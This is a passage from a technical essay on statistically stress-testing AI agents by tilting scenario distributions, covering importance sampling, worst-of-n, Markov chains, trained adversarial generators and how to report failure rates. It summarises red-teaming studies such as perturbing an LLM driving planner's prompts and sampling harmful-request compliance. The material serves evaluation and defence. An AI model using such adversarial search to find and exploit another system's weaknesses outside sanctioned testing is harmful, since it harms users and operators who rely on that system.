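The method that takes the least compute is to draw N scenarios from P, run the agent on each, and treat the batch like a list of recorded sessions, giving scenario i a probability proportional to its weight, w_i = exp(L_i/τ). The same runs can be reused at every temperature τ.

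The usual check is the **effective sample size**, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision. For 1,000 draws in the four-class example, it is about 979 at τ = 1, 114 at τ = 0.2 and 4 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a single contrived session, if the batch contains one, carries about half the total weight.

A batch may contain no contrived scenarios, and reweighting cannot add them. A class with a probability of 0.1% is missing from 1,000 draws 37% of the time. The effective sample size is higher when contrived scenarios are missing, typically 25 rather than 4 at τ = 0.1, yet such a batch typically puts the soft worst-case loss at 0.318 when the true value is 0.383. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable sign of a poor estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence of a good estimate. The batch average of the weights is correct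 on average, but its logarithm tends to be too low, so reweighting tends to understate the soft worst-case loss.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the required number of draws is roughly exp(KL(Q\*‖P)), provided that the logarithms of the weights don't vary much under Q\*. Each draw is an agent run, so a tilt of 5 nats needs about 150 runs and one of 10 nats about 22,000. A tilt of 20 nats, the budget that Cohen and colleagues gave their teacher for a whole conversation, needs about 485 million.

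For a small catalogue, the exp(KL) rule gives too few draws. At τ = 0.1, the tilt in the example has a divergence of 4.26 nats, which corresponds to 71 draws, but that many draws have only a 7% chance of including a contrived scenario. The logarithms of the weights vary a lot here, so exp(KL) is better read as a minimum.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that a reweighted batch below the required size can give a wrong estimate that hardly varies from batch to batch. Their example is the share of the test that comes from scenarios with modest weights. A batch that small almost always contains only such scenarios, so it puts the share at exactly 1, whatever the true value. They therefore distrust the common practice of judging accuracy from the variance within the sample.

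A tester who knows the highest possible loss can draw exactly from the tilted distribution by rejection sampling. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the tester draws a scenario from P, runs the agent, and keeps the scenario with probability exp((L − 1)/τ). The kept scenarios follow the Gibbs tilt exactly, and the tester doesn't need to know Z. In the example, one accepted scenario takes about 2.5 runs on average at τ = 1, 65 at τ = 0.2 and 479 at τ = 0.1. If the method fails, the tester will notice, because the budget will run out before enough scenarios are collected.

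A compromise is to draw a fresh batch of n for each test scenario and pick one member at random in proportion to its weight. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this procedure for language-model answers, with a reward where a stress test has a loss. The divergence from the exact tilt to the distribution of the picks is at most

log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. At τ = 0.2 in the example, CV² is 7.7, so batches of 100 leave an error of at most 0.075 nats. At τ = 0.1 it is 240, and even batches of 1,000 leave up to 0.21 nats. The error falls as 1/n, and the paper proves that no sharper rate holds in general.

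For losses between 0 and 1, the error is guaranteed to stay below ε, whatever P is, if τ is at least 1/log(1 + 4nε). With batches of n = 1,000 and an error of 0.1 nats, this guarantee covers temperatures down to 0.17.

### The worst of n draws

As τ goes to zero, picking from a batch in proportion to weight becomes picking its worst member. Worst-of-n testing does this directly: draw n scenarios from P, run the agent on all of them, and keep the one with the highest loss. (In work on language models, where the aim is to choose good answers, it is known as best-of-n.)

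Its divergence from P has a simple limit. Rank every scenario by its loss, so that a draw from P has a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, so it has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, a step that *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) sets out for image models. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. Because the average of log u under it is −1/n,

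KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a shorter proof that also covers continuous outcomes. The proof starts from idealised draws with no ties, for which the formula is exact, and maps them to actual rewards and outputs. This mapping cannot increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality.

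The bound is loose when many scenarios have the same loss. Beirami and colleagues give the case of two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. The same thing happens with any pass/fail loss. If the agent fails 2% of the time, the worst of n draws is nearly always a failure once n reaches a few hundred, and the divergence levels off at log 50, or 3.9 nats.

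The table applies the method to the four classes. Its last column gives the expected loss of a Gibbs tilt with the same divergence.

| n | Routine | Ambiguous | Tool failure | Contrived | KL in nats | Upper bound | Expected loss | Expected loss of the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 46.8% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 13.3% | 77.2% | 9.5% | 3.36 | 3.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
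| 1,000 | 0% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 5.17 | 5.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate of the divergence, which uses the reference probability of whatever the method selected. Based on tens of thousands of random numerical trials, they conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true value. For n = 1,000 in the example, it averages 5.18, and the true value is 5.17. Computing the estimate requires the probability of the whole group of tied scenarios, which a tester with free-form emails may not know.

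Worst-of-n has no built-in temperature. To relate it to the tilt, a tester can take the divergence at a given n, from the formula or from the better estimate, and find by bisection the τ whose tilt has the same divergence. For worst-of-10, the true divergence of 0.90 nats gives a τ of about 0.19. The two methods still select different scenarios at that temperature, with worst-of-10 picking three times as many ambiguous requests as the tilt and far fewer contrived scenarios.

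*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) identifies the one case in which the Gibbs-tilted and worst-of-n distributions coincide exactly, which is when the gap between a scenario's loss and the highest possible loss follows an exponential distribution. If the average gap is s and the maximum loss is b, a scenario of rank u has loss b + s · log u, and its Gibbs weight is proportional to u^(s/τ). This equals the worst-of-n density when n = 1 + s/τ. Stress tests rarely meet this condition, because it requires most scenarios to lie near the worst possible loss, whereas most sessions with a decent agent are nearly harmless.

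Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that if the loss adds up over the steps and n = exp(total budget), the divergence per step between worst-of-n and the tilt approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. For 50 turns at 0.1 nats each, n would be about 148. Mroueh's bound for finite n is too loose to be useful at the budgets a stress test would use. For a loss between 0 and 1, with τ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.82 nats, it limits the discrepancy only to about 600 nats.

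For some purposes, worst-of-n works better than the tilt. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) points out that its objective, which targets the best-of-n distribution, depends only on how the rewards rank. The tester therefore only has to decide whether a wiped mailbox is worse than a misdirected email, not how many times worse. The density n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so no class can grow by more than a factor of n, even if the loss has a heavy tail. In the previous section, the judge misread one routine session in 200, and these false alarms made up 22.6% of the tilted test at τ = 0.2. Under worst-of-10, they make up 4.4% at a similar divergence. A tester who trusts the ranking of losses more than their sizes should probably prefer worst-of-n.

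Each selected scenario takes n runs, so selecting 100 scenarios with n = 10 takes 1,000 runs. If most batches contain only passes, n is too small. Once doubling n no longer changes the selected scenarios, they have reached the top of the scale and the formula overstates the divergence.

In conversations, the tester can also apply the method turn by turn, drawing several user messages and continuing with the worst. This finds severe conversations with far fewer draws than comparing complete ones, but the tester needs a loss that sensibly scores unfinished conversations. Divergence also accumulates quickly, by up to 9.7 nats when the tester takes the worse of two messages at each of 50 turns.

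### Markov chains and gradual tilting

Independent draws waste what the tester has learned. If a tool failure has just caused trouble, a slightly different tool failure may cause more, and a Markov chain exploits this by changing one scenario a little at a time. The standard algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, works as follows:

1. Start from a scenario x drawn from P.
2. Redraw part of it from P while holding the rest fixed, for instance a new request in the same inbox. Call the result y.
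3. Run the agent on y. Move to y with probability exp((L(y) − L(x))/τ), or with certainty if y has the higher loss. Otherwise, record x again.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each scenario in proportion to its probability under the Gibbs-tilted distribution. Sampling doesn't require computing Z, and it uses P only in the redrawing step.

The chain can take very many steps to match the tilted distribution. Suppose that step 2 replaces the whole scenario in the four-class example, with τ = 0.2. The chain moves to a contrived scenario about once in 1,000 steps, then stays on contrived scenarios for about 69 steps because it rejects most moves to milder ones. A chain of 1,000 steps therefore typically contains either no contrived scenarios or several dozen in a row, so their share may be 0% or well above the correct 6.5%. Changing less of the scenario at each step helps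 if failures resemble one another, but makes it harder for the chain to move from one kind of failure to another. The warning signs are long stretches without an accepted move and disagreement between chains with different starting points.

Noise in the loss causes a subtler error. If the tester runs the agent once per scenario and keeps that score, the chain gets stuck on scenarios where the agent did badly by chance. In the long run, it samples from a distribution tilted by the losses of single runs instead of by each scenario's average loss.

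Sequential Monte Carlo works on many scenarios in parallel and lowers the temperature in stages. It draws a batch from P, reweights it for a high temperature, and resamples, which copies scenarios with high weights and drops those with low weights. A few Markov chain moves then turn the copies into different scenarios before the method repeats the process at a lower temperature. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe the same resampling in particle filters, which build up each sample step by step.

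Tilting can be done in stages because exponential weights multiply, so tilting by exp(5L) twice is the same as tilting by exp(10L) once. Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for the penalised objective and use it to split language-model training into two stages. In the four-class example, going straight from P to τ = 0.1 leaves an effective sample size of 0.4% of the batch. With an intermediate stage at τ = 0.2, the effective sample size is 11% of the batch after the first stage and 23% after the second.

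That gain assumes that the Markov chain moves produce new scenarios, because resampling only copies existing ones. If the first batch contains no contrived scenario, a move has to find one. A move could plausibly do so if a contrived scenario, in which every tool gives a false confirmation, is a few changes away from one in which a single tool does, but this is unlikely if the two have nothing in common. When all the final scenarios descend from two or three members of the first batch, the method has failed, even if the effective sample size was high at every stage. Each round of moves requires one agent run per scenario, so ten stages with 1,000 scenarios and two rounds of moves per stage take about 20,000 runs after the first batch.

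### Training a generator

The most expensive option is to train a model G that writes hard scenarios by itself. G starts as a copy of P, usually a language model or a traffic model. Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps: G produces a scenario, the agent runs on it, and the training algorithm changes G to make that scenario more likely if

L(x) − τ · log(G(x)/P(x))

is above the recent average, and less likely if it is below. The average of this quantity under G is the adversary's usual objective. By the identity behind the Gibbs solution, it equals τ · log Z − τ · KL(G‖Q\*), so raising it brings G closer to the tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with a clean statement of this equivalence in 2022. In the budget form, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that a model within the budget whose expected reward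 is nearly the best possible must also be close to the tilt.

A generator G can be close to Q\* in KL(G‖Q\*) and still miss whole kinds of failure. This divergence is an average over the scenarios G produces, so it penalises G heavily for producing scenarios that the tilt would not, but only lightly for leaving some out. If G reproduces the tilt at τ = 0.2 in every respect except that it never writes a contrived scenario, its score falls from 0.166 to 0.152, a difference easily lost in the noise of training. G learns only from scenarios it writes, so once it has nearly stopped writing one kind, training is unlikely to bring that kind back. This is called **mode collapse**, and in the extreme G produces only small variations on one successful attack.

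Near-duplicate scenarios are the obvious sign that G is missing some failures. The identity provides a better check, because it implies that G's penalised score can never exceed the soft worst-case loss. If reweighting a batch from P gives an estimate of that loss clearly higher than G's score, G is missing something. An estimate that isn't higher is weaker evidence that G covers the failures, since the batch may have missed the same ones.

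If the tester can compute G(x) and P(x), they can also correct an imperfect generator by weighting each scenario from G by P(x) · exp(L(x)/τ)/G(x). By the result of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of draws this needs depends on KL(Q\*‖G), whereas training minimises KL(G‖Q\*). KL(Q\*‖G) is infinite if G gives no probability to some scenarios in the tilt. Drawing half the scenarios from G and half from P keeps the divergence finite and needs at most about twice as many draws as either source would need alone.

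### Learning from pairs of scenarios

Reinforcement learning is often unstable in this setting. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* attributes the instability to noisy gradients and the large space of possible trajectories. It instead trains its adversary on pairs of scenarios, using a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

The method starts from the rearranged Gibbs formula, L(x) = τ · log(Q\*(x)/P(x)) + τ · log Z. For two scenarios in the same context, such as two continuations of the same traffic scene, Z is the same, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

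L(x) − L(y) = τ · [log(Q\*(x)/P(x)) − log(Q\*(y)/P(y))]

Next comes an assumption about the labels that say which of the two scenarios is worse for the agent. Under the **Bradley–Terry model**, the label names x with probability σ(L(x) − L(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal losses give a fair coin toss, and a large difference gives near certainty. Replacing Q\* with the generator G in the expression for the loss difference gives the probability that G assigns to the label, and training minimises

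−log σ( τ · [log(G(x)/P(x)) − log(G(y)/P(y))] )

averaged over pairs in which the label named x. This is an ordinary classification loss. Its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which requires the bracket, multiplied by τ, to equal L(x) − L(y) for every pair. Only the Gibbs tilt does that, provided that the comparisons link all the scenarios in the support and that G is flexible enough to represent it.

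If the labels follow σ((L(x) − L(y))/s) and the training loss has a coefficient b in place of τ, the resulting generator has temperature b · s. For τ = 0.2, a tester could use s = 1 and b = 0.2, but a catastrophe with loss 1 would then win against a harmless session only 73% of the time. With s = 0.2 and b = 1, the generator at the optimum is the same, but the catastrophe wins 99.3% of the time, and the less noisy labels make training easier.

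The derivation fails if the scenario with the higher loss is always labelled as the worse one. Take two equally common scenarios with losses of 0.30 and 0.31. At τ = 0.2, the tilt makes the slightly worse one 5% more common. With a deterministic label, however, the classifier should output a probability of 1, which σ reaches only when its argument is infinite. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two scenarios' probabilities for as long as it runs. With b = 0.2, the training objective can still improve after the worse scenario has become a hundred million times more common than the other. If the comparisons cover every pair, the optimum is the zero-temperature limit, where all the probability goes to the top-ranked scenario, whatever coefficient the tester chose.

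*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses deterministic labels of this kind. It discards pairs whose estimated losses are too close or whose trajectories are too similar, which removes the near-ties where a deterministic label distorts most. But training on the remaining pairs still pushes the generator to favour the preferred trajectory without limit, so the paper's claim that the loss recovers the Gibbs optimum does not hold for these labels. In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, before the generator gets close to collapse. The generator's effective temperature then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on τ.

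A tester can avoid the problem because, unlike someone collecting human preferences, the tester has numerical losses. One remedy is to draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Another is to drop the labels and fit the loss difference directly, by minimising the squared gap between the two sides of the equation above. The tilted distribution is the optimum of both methods, under the same conditions on coverage and flexibility. Neither method prevents mode collapse if all the pairs come from a generator that already produces only a narrow range of scenarios.

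### Saving agent runs with a cheaper loss

Running the agent usually takes more compute than any other step in these methods, so researchers often replace the real loss with a quick estimate. The driving adversary lays a proposed trajectory for another vehicle over recent trajectories of the car under test, then computes collisions and progress from the geometry, without running the simulator. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the results of real runs. In a separate check with 12,800 simulated runs, it ordered 80% of pairs correctly, and the worst candidate was among its top four 84% of the time. The car's average return was 29.9 under attacks chosen using the estimates and 27.6 under attacks chosen using the real results.

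Those figures are good enough for picking training material. They are less reliable for measuring an agent, since the geometry assumes that the car will drive as it did before, and an agent that reacts to the other vehicle may avoid the danger or make it worse. An adversary that optimises an estimate also favours scenarios where the estimate is wrong, as it does with a faulty judge.

The tester can draw scenarios using the estimated loss L̂, run the agent on them to measure the actual loss L, and multiply each scenario's weight by exp((L − L̂)/τ). This recovers the true tilt if the errors in L̂ are small compared with τ. At τ = 0.2, a scenario whose loss is underestimated by 0.5 needs about 12 times its original weight, but the tester will rarely have drawn it. Large corrections on a few scenarios indicate that the estimate is too inaccurate.

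*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) saves computation in a different way. It attacks game-playing and robot-control agents by altering the images they see, and searches for the attack settings that do the most damage. Short "scout" runs are used to pick promising settings, and longer runs to confirm them, because the setting that does best in many short runs does so partly by luck.

They also steer each round towards what worked before. If a share p of the proposals is effective, a batch of b contains at least one effective proposal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b. For a batch of 50, raising p from 1% to 5% raises that chance from 39% to 92%. On 26 Atari games, their search increased the agents' normalised loss of reward from the baseline's 0.497 to 1.034. But it searches for the strongest attack without a reference distribution of attacks, so how often a setting turns up has no meaning.

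### Finding one failure or sampling them all

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, also models the adversary as making a sequence of decisions. The adversary is usually rewarded for causing a failure, and rewarded more if the disturbances that cause it are probable, so it searches for the single most likely failure.

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) apply the framework to language models that drive a simulated car in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*. They freeze the traffic at one moment and let the adversary change the prompt in up to nine ways, such as hiding the speeds of other cars, adding sensor noise or shuffling the details. After each change, they sample several decisions from the model and score how inconsistent or harmful those decisions are. The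 adversary's reward is the increase in that score.

They use Monte Carlo tree search to choose the changes. The search grows a tree of possible sequences, spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, and reserves some for branches it has hardly tried. It stores the model's answers so that it never queries the model twice with the same prompt. Their version has no term for probability and relies on the short list of allowed changes to keep the scenarios realistic.

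Nine possible changes give only 240 distinct prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that covering all of them in 20 traffic situations, with five samples each, takes 24,000 model outputs and can cost more than $100. That is about $5 per situation. A tester who can afford this, and who can say how likely each of the 240 prompts is, can compute the Gibbs tilt directly without a search. Tree search is worthwhile when the tree is too large for that, as with a simulated user who can say anything at each of 20 turns. Its visit counts depend on how the search explores the tree, so a tester shouldn't read them as each failure's share of the tilted test.

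The most likely failure can be unrepresentative. Suppose an assistant fails in one scenario that occurs with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and in 5,000 differently worded versions of an ambiguous request, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The first failure is the most likely one, but it accounts for only 2% of all failures, so fixing it would barely improve the assistant. Sampling from P restricted to failures, which is the tilt's zero-temperature limit for a pass/fail loss, would return a version of the ambiguous request 98% of the time. One clear and probable failure may be enough for debugging, but a developer deciding what to fix first needs the distribution of failures.

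Rejection sampling draws scenarios from P and keeps the failures, which gives samples from P conditioned on failure. At a failure rate of 2%, each failure takes about 50 runs to find, and at one in a million the method is impractical. Multilevel splitting, a rare-event method from engineering, can handle rates this low. It sets a series of rising loss thresholds, keeps the scenarios above each one, and refills the batch with Markov chain moves before the next. If a tenth of the batch passes each threshold, six levels reach a one-in-a-million failure. With 1,000 scenarios per level and a few moves for each, that takes tens of thousands of runs instead of many millions. Splitting is sequential Monte Carlo with hard thresholds in place of exponential weights, and both fail when all the survivors share a few ancestors. Splitting also needs a graded loss, because a pass/fail score has no intermediate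 thresholds.

Engineers who use the exponential tilt to study rare events weight each sampled failure by P(x)/Q(x) to estimate the failure rate under P. A stress tester can do the same with any of these methods for which that ratio is known, and so estimate the failure rate in ordinary use even when most of the sampled scenarios are failures.

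## Checking and reporting the results

A tilted test produces many failures by design. Suppose the office assistant fails in 2% of ordinary sessions, and the tester scores each session as a pass or a fail. At τ = 0.2, the tilt raises the failure rate to 75%. For an assistant that fails in 1% of ordinary sessions, the tilted rate is 60%. At τ = 0.1, the two assistants fail in 99.8% and 99.6% of tilted sessions. These figures depend more on the temperature than on the assistant, and none of them estimates how often real users will see a failure. Hand-picked tests have the same problem. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator, points out that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the scenarios don't occur in their natural proportions.

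The assistant's 75% failure rate does prove that a harmful mix of scenarios exists 2.4 nats from P. A developer who thinks usage could change that much has reason to worry, and one who doesn't can still study the failures to find their causes.

### Recovering the rate in ordinary use

A tester who knows how likely each scenario is under both distributions can undo the tilt. For any result f(x), such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass,

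E_P[f] = E_Q[ f(x) · P(x)/Q(x) ]

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is an importance weight. The equation holds as long as Q(x) is positive for every scenario where P(x) and f(x) are both nonzero. For the Gibbs tilt, the weight is Z · exp(−L(x)/τ), so the scenarios whose probability the adversary raised most get the smallest weights.

In the four-class example at τ = 0.2, each tool failure has a weight of 0.069 and each contrived scenario a weight of 0.015. These two classes make up 34% of the test, and weighting reduces this to 2.0%, the correct rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for 1,000 draws from P. Sampling from P would need about 21,000 runs to reach the same standard error. If the tester doesn't know Z and divides by the sum of the weights instead, the advantage falls from a factor of 21 to about 10.

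Several groups have compared such estimates with brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used Gibbs-tilted inputs to estimate how often a small language model would rank a particular token first. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs, their two tilted samplers gave much better estimates than plain sampling. But many of the raw estimates in the study were zero, and Wu and Hilton had to apply a fitted correction before scoring them. A tilted sampler is no help when failures are too hard for it to find even one.

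In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the weights to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

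Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to challenge an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, and used importance weights to recover its crash rate in natural traffic. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track, the estimate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary simulated traffic would produce a crash about every 330 miles, so the method wasn't really needed here. It would be far more useful for testing a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash only once in about 330,000 miles.

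Every error in P also carries over into the recovered rate. Liu and colleagues checked their P by simulating traffic with only human drivers. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records, and the types of crash also closely matched local records. The researchers had no comparable data for traffic density and speed, and a correct crash rate among human drivers doesn't establish that people would behave the same way around an automated car.

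### When the weights fail

The number of runs needed to recover an average under P depends on KL(P‖Q), the reverse of the divergence in the adversary's penalty, KL(Q‖P). Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a general average takes roughly exp(KL(P‖Q)) runs. The table gives both divergences for the four-class example, where the true average loss is 0.083.

| Scenarios drawn from | KL(Q‖P) in nats | KL(P‖Q) in nats | Standard error of the average loss, 1,000 runs |
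|---|---|---|---|
| P itself | 0 | 0 | 0.0036 |
| Tilt at τ = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.0012 |
| Tilt at τ = 0.1 | 4.26 | 2.99 | 0.0085 |
| Tilt at τ = 0.05 | 6.59 | 11.47 | 0.66 |

The mild tilt performs better than plain sampling. The severe tilts do worse because they rarely sample the routine sessions that account for most of the average. KL(Q‖P) can't exceed 6.91 nats here, but KL(P‖Q) grows without limit as τ falls.

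At τ = 0.05 the tester will probably not notice the problem. About 93% of batches of 1,000 contain no routine or ambiguous requests. In those batches, the estimated average loss is about 0.014, a sixth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 0.002. If the tester divides by the sum of the weights, the estimated failure rate is 100%, because every session in the batch is a failure.

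Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many batches, and accepting the sample size if that average is small, for instance below 1%. Here the average is about 18% for batches of 3,000 draws, so the check correctly rejects that sample size. A tester who looks at only one batch can still be misled, because 81% of batches contain nothing routine or ambiguous, and in those the largest share is only about 0.7%. A tester who knows the exact ratios P/Q has a better check for a single batch, because the ratios must average 1 under Q. In these misleading batches they average about 0.02, so about 98% of ordinary use is missing.

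The exact tilt of a bounded loss has bounded weights, so the variance is at least finite. A trained generator may make some ordinary scenarios far rarer than P does, which can make the variance infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error is then infinite too. Drawing half the scenarios from P prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2. With τ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, this mixing reduces the standard error in the table from 0.66 to 0.0042. Angell and colleagues similarly mix the original model into their unsafe copy.

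Some searches produce no usable importance weights. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes importance sampling as an option when the distribution that generated the tests is known or can be approximated. A tree search or a person inventing attacks does not give the tester such a distribution.

The estimate leaves out any failure region that the sampler never visits. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested a simulated cruise control whose failure probability, established with 100 million samples, was 0.00845, and the weighted estimate converged quickly to that value. In the same paper, a learned statistical model of where a simulated quadrotor fails missed some of the failure points. If a sampler never leaves the failure region that such a model has learned, its estimate will converge just as smoothly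 to a value that is too low.

### The guarantee over a KL budget

A test with a budget can support a claim about deployment even though its failure rate can't. For every distribution Q within δ nats of P,

E_Q[L] ≤ min over τ > 0 of ( τδ + τ · log E_P[exp(L/τ)] )

In finance, the right-hand side is called the entropic value at risk. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) converts a budget of δ to a level of exp(−δ), so a budget of 3 nats corresponds to about 5%. If the tester keeps only the worst 5% of ordinary sessions, their distribution is about 3 nats from P, so the guarantee covers it. For the four-class assistant, the average loss over those sessions is 0.47, and the bound for 3 nats is 0.67.

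The bound holds at any τ, so an imperfect choice of temperature only makes it looser. But it requires the true value of E_P[exp(L/τ)], or equivalently the true optimum of the adversary's problem. Running an adversary and measuring the loss gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If a generator reaches an expected loss of 0.28 within 0.82 nats, the worst case is at least 0.28, but it could still be 0.33, as it is in the example.

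Estimating the expectation from draws of P tends to give a bound that is too low. If a batch of 1,000 draws contains no contrived scenarios and has the other classes in their usual proportions, a tester would compute a bound of 0.62 for 3 nats. The adversary can reach 0.67, so the claimed guarantee would be false.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, prove that estimating the soft worst-case loss from a sample gives a value that is too low on average whenever the loss varies. In their insurance example, the gap was largest at low temperatures and still significant with 500 samples. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't fix this, because its resamples can't contain a disaster that isn't in the original data. They instead fit a distribution with extra emphasis on the tail, simulate from it to measure the bias, and correct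 for it. This should work when extreme losses are larger versions of moderate ones, but it can't be relied on for an assistant that handles small inboxes perfectly and wipes large ones.

A cruder correction needs no assumption about the tail if the loss has a maximum. If 1,000 draws from P contain no example of some kind of scenario, its probability is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The tester can add an imaginary class with a probability of 0.3% and the maximum loss of 1. In the batch above, this raises the 3-nat bound from 0.62 to 0.72, which is above the true value of 0.67. This calculation treats the frequencies of the other classes as exact. More draws from P would tighten the bound.

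Even a valid guarantee covers nothing outside the support of P. In an example from *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), the KL worst case barely differed from the ordinary average because the catastrophe had zero probability under the reference distribution.

The guarantee also bounds only the average loss, not the worst accident in a large deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves this by adding a rare, very harmful component to a distribution of losses. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, one session in a million has a loss above 13.8. A change of at most 0.00003 nats can raise that one-in-a-million threshold to 23.8 or more.

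Finally, the guarantee depends on P being right. Faury and colleagues use a shrinking budget that allows only for sampling error in P. In large samples, the resulting bound is at least the true average loss under P with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but it offers almost no protection if people start to use the agent differently.

### Comparing two agents

Assistant A is the assistant from the four-class example. Assistant B is slower and fussier, with a loss of 0.10 on routine requests, but it handles difficult situations better. Its losses are 0.20 on ambiguous requests, 0.30 on tool failures and 1.00 on contrived scenarios.

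| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss under P | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| Soft worst-case loss, τ = 0.2 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Soft worst-case loss, τ = 0.05 | 0.657 | 0.655 |
| Worst expected loss within 0.82 nats | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Assistant A does better on average, but B does better once the temperature falls below about 0.32. At τ = 0.05 the difference almost disappears, because both scores depend on the contrived class, where both assistants fail completely. That class has a loss of 1.00 and a rarity penalty of 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.345, which leaves 0.655. A tester who used only this temperature would miss B's much better handling of tool failures.

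Each assistant faced its own adversary. At τ = 0.2, the adversary's divergence was 0.82 nats against A but only 0.29 against B, because B has fewer weak points that are worth the penalty. The expected losses in those two tests, 0.329 and 0.189, are therefore not directly comparable, since they are averages at different divergences. The fair comparisons are the soft worst-case loss at a common τ and the worst expected loss at a common δ.

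When both assistants take the same fixed test, the winner depends on whose weaknesses shaped the test. On the scenarios tilted against A, the average loss is 0.329 for A and 0.229 for B, so B wins. On those tilted against B, it is 0.180 for A and 0.189 for B, so A wins. Sharing a test does take less computation and remove some of the noise.

A fixed test is even more misleading after a repair. Suppose a developer retrains A to handle tool failures, cutting its loss there from 0.70 to 0.05, but this also makes it reckless with ambiguous requests, raising its loss there from 0.30 to 0.70. A appears to improve on the old stress test, where its average loss falls from 0.329 to 0.213. But against a new adversary at τ = 0.2, the soft worst-case loss rises from 0.166 to 0.276. The old test is still worth keeping to check that old failures haven't returned.

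Using traffic that adapted to the car under test, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe got stuck in a small roundabout only when another car entered at one particular relative position. A fixed set of tests would probably have missed this failure, which the developers then corrected.

A shared adversary is appropriate when the question is instead whether one agent is better than another under every plausible change in use. The tester takes the difference between the two agents' losses in each scenario, then has one adversary shift the scenario distribution to make the better agent's average lead as small as possible. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) does this for statistical predictors, computing the smallest expected gain within a KL budget. Assistant A stays ahead of B under every change of up to 0.055 nats. The smallest change that eliminates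 this lead raises tool failures from 1.9% of sessions to about 7%. A developer who considers such an increase unlikely can choose A with some confidence.

Comparisons also require the same number of attempts per scenario. Angell and colleagues gave small open models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% and Qwen with 63.9%. These percentages are sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to comply with about 63% of the requests.

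### Checking whether scenarios are realistic

A tester needs more than one check because different checks catch different errors. For example, a low divergence shows that the test distribution is close to P, but P may be unrealistic.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to separate test scenarios from logs | systematic differences, such as invented emails that are all too tidy | rare oddities, and anything missing from the logs too |
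| Likelihood under a second model that played no part in P | scenarios that exploit a quirk of P | quirks that both models share |
| Physical or procedural rules | impossible or unwinnable scenarios | possible ones that make no sense |
| Blind human ratings | strange motives, tone or context | wrong frequencies |

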